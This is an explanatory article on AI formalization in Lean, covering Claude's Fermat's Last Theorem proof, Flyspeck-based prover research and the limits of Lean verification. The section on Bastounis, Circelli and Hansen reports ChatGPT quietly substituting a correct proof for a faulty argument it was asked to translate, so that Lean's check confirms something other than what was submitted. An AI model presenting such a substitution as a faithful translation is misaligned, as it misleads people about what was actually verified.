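### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem began in 2024, with £1 million in funding for five years. He had promised to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, without proving those results. The blueprint for this first phase is 86 pages long. Between 7 and 17 August 2026, agents running Anthropic's AI model Claude formalized the whole proof.

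Earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic reports that the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The later run used Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. It kept a graph of theorem statements, each with a description in ordinary language, and agents used the graph to choose what to prove next. Before work on a statement began, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones. The graph is close to a blueprint, except that the agents wrote most of it as they went along.

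According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof's opening steps follow the blueprint from Buzzard's project, and the agents adapted 106 files from that project and from an earlier formalization of the theorem for certain exponents. People sometimes set priorities, but they wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines.

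| Project | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Flyspeck | 11 years, about 20 work-years | about 500,000 |
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | nearly two years, with the last five days by Gauss | about 60,000 |
| Sphere packing, dimensions 8 and 24 | two more weeks by Gauss | about 200,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, by Claude | 11 days | about 13 million |

Claude's proof has about 26 times as many lines as Flyspeck, but the ratio doesn't measure how much more mathematics it contains. About 2.5 million of Claude's lines are automatically generated boilerplate, and Gauss more than halved its own code without changing the theorems. HOL Light and Lean scripts use different languages, and the totals leave out much of the library code each proof depends on. Flyspeck's line count also doesn't reflect the 5,000 processor-hours spent on inequalities. The time each project took is more informative,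 although the 11 days exclude the failed attempts and the years people spent on mathlib.

In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Buzzard said he had successfully compiled and checked the proof, which took nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib. He thought it taught people essentially nothing mathematically, because he was already 99.9% sure of the theorem and the formalization faithfully followed the early literature. In Hales's terms, Claude was a scribe. Buzzard was still excited, because AI systems that can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days could soon check current research and expose arguments that experts have never written down in full.

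Buzzard does not think his own project is over. He still has to add fundamental objects of modern number theory to mathlib, and Anthropic says Claude's code is not yet in a form the library would accept. He also promised a document that lets people explore the modern proof, which differs from the 1990s argument that Claude formalized. He doubts that Anthropic will write such a document.

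## What did Flyspeck contribute to AI provers and to checking their work?

Years before Gauss and Claude, researchers used Flyspeck to train and test programs that search for proofs. It contained thousands of complete, computer-readable proofs, and HOL Light could check any new proof a program produced. Cezary Kaliszyk and Josef Urban, whom Hales and colleagues list among Flyspeck's authors, started this work while the project was still running.

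### Finding the right lemmas

In HOL Light, a proof usually has to cite earlier theorems by name. Hales says searching for them took much of the time spent writing proof scripts, and he recorded about ten thousand of his own searches. Automatic provers, which look for a proof without human help, have a similar problem because they work best with a short list of relevant facts, not a library of thousands.

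Kaliszyk and Urban (2012), in *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck*, trained programs to choose which earlier theorems to give automatic provers. For each new theorem, a program compared its symbols and types with those of earlier theorems, checked which facts their proofs had used, and ranked all the available theorems. It then passed the top 8, 32, 128 or 512 to the provers. In one easy example, the theorem that x = y exactly when 1/x = 1/y, HOL Light's record of the human proof lists seven facts, including the definition of "and". Only one has any real content, that 1/(1/x) = x, and a prover given this fact can finish at once.

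The test replayed Flyspeck's development from the axioms onwards. For each of 14,185 theorems, the programs could learn only from what came before it. Several methods run in parallel on 14 processors proved 39% of the theorems within 30 seconds each, and all the methods in the study together proved 56%. The theorems include the parts of HOL Light's standard library that Flyspeck needs, and people had already divided the work into small lemmas and stated each one correctly, so the results don't show that the programs could have written 39% of the Kepler proof.

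Automatic proofs were better training data than human proofs. HOL Light recorded an average of about 62 dependencies per theorem for the human proofs, many of them irrelevant, while the automatic proofs, which covered the easier theorems, used about four. Kaliszyk and Urban therefore preferred to train on automatic proofs where they had them, and added the new proofs that the trained programs helped to find. This raised the number of theorems with an automatic proof from 6,104 to 6,998. Later provers also learn from proofs they have found, on a much larger scale.

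Before this work on Flyspeck, Urban had applied machine learning to the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and Isabelle had a popular tool, Sledgehammer, that sent problems to outside provers. Flyspeck appealed to Kaliszyk and Urban because it covered a lot of standard mathematics and its parts had to fit together to prove one final theorem. It also came with a book that explained the same proof in ordinary language.

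### Early autoformalization

The book was useful for research on *autoformalization*, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematics into formal statements and proofs. Translation programs usually learn from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and Hales's tracking codes already paired lemmas in the book with HOL Light theorems. He had also matched over 200 concepts between the two, which *Developing Corpus-based Translation Methods between Informal and Formal Mathematics* (2014) proposed using as a dictionary.

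A few hundred pairs were not enough, so Kaliszyk, Urban and Jiří Vyskočil made more by working backwards from the formal text. HOL Light writes the sum of two vectors as "vector_add u v", and their program turned this into "u + v", as a mathematician would write it. A translator had to work out from context which of several kinds of addition the plus sign meant. *Semantic Parsing of Mathematics by Context-based Learning from Aligned Corpora* (2016) used about 22,000 such pairs. They were easier to translate than real prose because fixed rules had produced the informal versions.

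Hales's links between Flyspeck and its book were a useful early resource, but they were too few for the neural methods that later prevailed. *First Experiments with Neural Translation of Informal to Formal Mathematics* (2018) put their number at about 500 and used Mizar instead, which supplied about a million pairs.

### HolStep and HOList

Two datasets brought Flyspeck to researchers in deep learning. *HolStep* (Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy, 2017) drew on 11,400 proofs from Flyspeck and HOL Light's analysis library. François Chollet and Christian Szegedy worked at Google. The three researchers trained neural networks to predict whether a finished proof had needed a given intermediate statement. Half of the statements were needed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The proofs supplied about two million training examples and about 196,000 test examples, and the training and test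 sets normally came from different theorems.

The best network was right 83% of the time, but a very simple model that used only which symbols or characters appeared reached 71%. Giving the networks the theorem being proved did not improve the result. Kaliszyk and his co-authors concluded that the networks were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

In *HOList* (2019), Bansal, Loos and colleagues, also at Google, built a prover that wrote whole proofs. At each step it chose one of 41 tactics (commands that reduce a goal to simpler goals) and the earlier theorems to use with it. HOL Light carried out the tactic and returned any remaining goals. The prover first learned by imitating human proofs, then by attempting 2,000 theorems per round and training on the proofs it found.

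This experiment used Flyspeck only for testing. Bansal and his colleagues trained the prover on HOL Light's basic theorems and its complex analysis library, then tried it on 2,000 theorems from Flyspeck. It proved 752 of them, or 37.6% (the paper prints 37.0%). The same version proved 36.3% of the complex analysis theorems set aside for validation, so its performance carried over to material it had not trained on.

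Bansal and colleagues wanted a proof assistant with a record of large formalizations, and they cited Flyspeck's proof of the Kepler conjecture as their reason for choosing HOL Light. They wrote that they knew of no comprehensive coverage of fundamental mathematics in Lean.

### Lean as training data and as judge

HOList had 29,462 theorems, including Flyspeck's, while Lean's library, mathlib, had nearly 300,000 by October 2026, according to Hales. In his slides *Lean*, de Moura calls mathlib "the dataset every AI math system trains on". He created Lean, so he has an interest in saying so, and "every" is hard to verify. But *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, another set of his slides, quotes SIGPLAN, a professional association for programming-language researchers, as calling Lean the de facto choice for AI systems that do mathematics.

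Lean also checks the provers' work during training. In *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), a language model writes a group of complete proofs for a formal statement. Lean compiles each one, and a proof gets the reward for success only if all of it passes. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. Suppose the model makes four attempts, one passes, and the rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure scores about −0.6. If all four fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that statement.

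This method needs statements but no human proofs. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, used it with far more data. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million problems into Lean, from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions, and the main training used 80 million formal problems. For very hard problems, AlphaProof also trained on variants of the problem, which gave it easier successes to learn from. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

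AI provers have improved quickly since then. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two Lean systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. AlphaProof's collection of statements without proofs resembles Formal Abstracts, but DeepMind wanted exercises for a machine rather than a reference work for mathematicians. The similarity is not evidence that Hales influenced AlphaProof.

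There is no firm evidence that any leading prover still trains on Flyspeck. The experiments that used it date from 2012 to 2019, and HOL Light scripts do not run in Lean. Flyspeck's code remains public, so developers of general language models may well include it with the other public code they train on, but they rarely publish enough detail to confirm this.

### Jesse Han, Jason Rute and Josef Urban

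Some of the people stayed in the field when it moved to Lean. Jesse Han took his doctorate under Hales and then worked on theorem proving at OpenAI, according to his AI Engineer conference biography. There he helped develop proof artifact co-training, which extracts extra exercises from the internal structure of existing formal proofs. With this method, a language model could prove about 48% of Lean test theorems, up from about 32%. Jason Rute, who co-authored Flyspeck's official account, also co-authored this work. Han also helped create miniF2F, a set of Olympiad-level problems for comparing provers across proof assistants. He later co-founded Math, Inc., the company behind Gauss.

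Hales supervised Han's doctorate and led a project that Rute contributed to, but these connections don't make him responsible for a training method developed at OpenAI or for what Gauss later proved.

Urban has kept working on autoformalization since his work on Flyspeck. In his October 2026 post, Hales lists Urban's formalization of large parts of James Munkres's topology textbook among the year's milestones. It produced 130,000 lines in two weeks, in a proof assistant based on set theory. In September 2026, Jared Lichtman launched a project more ambitious than Formal Abstracts, which left proofs out. His project aims to translate all known mathematics, including proofs, into formal code.

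### What does "checked in Lean" certify?

A mistranslated statement does little harm in training, since Lean can still check whether a proof of it is valid. The error matters much more when someone presents the statement as a theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard responded on Xena with *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which gives questions to ask before relying on such code.

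He first asks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. His example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would spot this mistake at once, but other statements take far longer to inspect. One draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Clay Institute problem of the kind Hales discussed in 2017, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond mathlib.

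The company Axiom has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem for which Hales's group in Pittsburgh had tried to write a formal abstract. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what Axiom's statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof rules out a definition that removes a genuine group from the list, since the theorem would then be false, but a definition that let in too much could leave the theorem provable but weaker than the real one.

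By Buzzard's count, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code have code that does not address the main theorem at all. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Buzzard expected the papers to pass his tests, but for many of them nobody had yet done all the checking.

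He also asks whether the code compiles. To compile Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic lent him. Compiling shows that a proof is correct only if the checker is sound. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a bug, since repaired, that let Lean's kernel accept a false proof in July 2026. Flyspeck guarded against such problems with repeated checks. Besides the team, Urban and an anonymous referee each ran the whole verification, and Mark Adams rechecked the main part in a separate system, HOL Zero.

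### A correct theorem with a different proof

A written proof may be wrong even when its formal translation states the theorem correctly and compiles. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument used the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean's check confirmed the theorem but not the submitted argument.

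This happens because an AI system usually revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't check whether the code still follows the original reasoning, and if that reasoning was wrong, the system has to replace it to get the code accepted.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that, with an outside force, solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. To bound the first m derivatives of the solution to an auxiliary equation, one lemma in the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. With m + 4 derivatives, the part of the input with frequency k shrinks like 1/|k|^(m+4). Solving the equation adds a factor of |k| and taking m derivatives adds a factor of |k|^m, which leaves 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite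 because any power above 2 is enough. The Lean proof instead sums terms of size 1/|k|⁴, so it uses one more derivative. The paper's stronger bound therefore looks right, but the Lean theorem does not establish it. A second mismatch, in a bound on pressure, involves a different estimate and a substantially different argument.

Neither example casts doubt on the main theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They argue that the proof needs the same peer review as any other. They also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. One reason is that mathematical text can define objects whose existence depends on such questions. This limit applies to a translator that must handle every possible text, and it is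 little help in estimating how often a good one will fail on ordinary papers.

Flyspeck did not check the 1998 papers either, but readers can at least use the codes in Hales's book to compare the revised proof with the formal one.

### Hales's approach to faithful translation

Hales's first safeguard was to keep the theorem's statement simple. The team removed volume from the Kepler theorem, and Hales notes that it could also have removed π by using a cube as the container instead of a ball. For a cube with sides of length s, the main term would be s³/√32, and readers would have one less definition to inspect. This safeguard works for sphere packing, but the classification of finite simple groups has no equally short statement.

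Hales wanted to avoid having two versions of the proof. Flyspeck had both a book and a set of proof scripts, which broke the software engineering rule "Don't Repeat Yourself". Under this rule, each piece of knowledge should have a single authoritative form. Generating the scripts from prose in a controlled natural language would keep the two consistent. But authors would have to accept the language's restrictions, and readers would still need to know exactly what its words meant.

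Most autoformalization instead has AI systems read ordinary papers. *AIProver* (2026) warns that when its Lean files compile but are still wrong, the most common reason is that they formalize a loose explanation of a concept, or another concept with a similar name. It tries to catch such mistakes with a blind back-translation, in which a model sees only the Lean code and writes in plain English what the code asserts. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen object that someone then has to check the back-translation as well.

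In an October 2026 post, Hales welcomed autoformalization as the realization of a dream that he and others in the field had held for years. He opened the post by saying that he values mathematics for its consistency and reliability. A correct statement with a checked proof is already very valuable for reliability, even if the prose needs more work, but it is less useful to someone who wants to learn why the theorem is true.

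### The Kepler conjecture as a test for Lean

The Kepler conjecture is now a challenge for provers. Kim Morrison submitted it to Lean's list of problems, where it was still unsolved on 12 June 2026, and no Lean proof seems to have appeared since. A solution must prove that the greatest possible sphere-packing density in three dimensions is π/√18. Flyspeck's main theorem gives only the upper bound, so a Lean proof must also include the easy part, which is showing that some packing, such as the cannonball pyramid, reaches this density.

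In June, mathlib still lacked much of what the hard part needs. It was missing Voronoi cells and packing density, which the eight-dimensional project had defined for itself. It was also missing the Delaunay decomposition, which is related to Voronoi cells and divides space into pieces with the balls' centres at their corners. It had no framework for replacing nonlinear conditions with linear programs, and no certified interval arithmetic. The interval arithmetic may be the hardest gap to fill, since checking the inequalities took most of Flyspeck's computing time. Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem showed that an AI system can formalize a very long argument, but that proof did not depend on calculations of this size.

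The entry's outline of the proof may also mislead a prover, because it describes the 1998 method of dividing space, which Hales later replaced. His 2012 book would be a better starting point. In his retrospective, he also suggested ways to reduce the computation, such as checking similar inequalities together or using machine learning to find a set that takes less time to verify. Flyspeck's team copied a statement by hand from Isabelle. A complete Lean proof would remove the need to rely on that copy by bringing the text and all three computations into one proof assistant.
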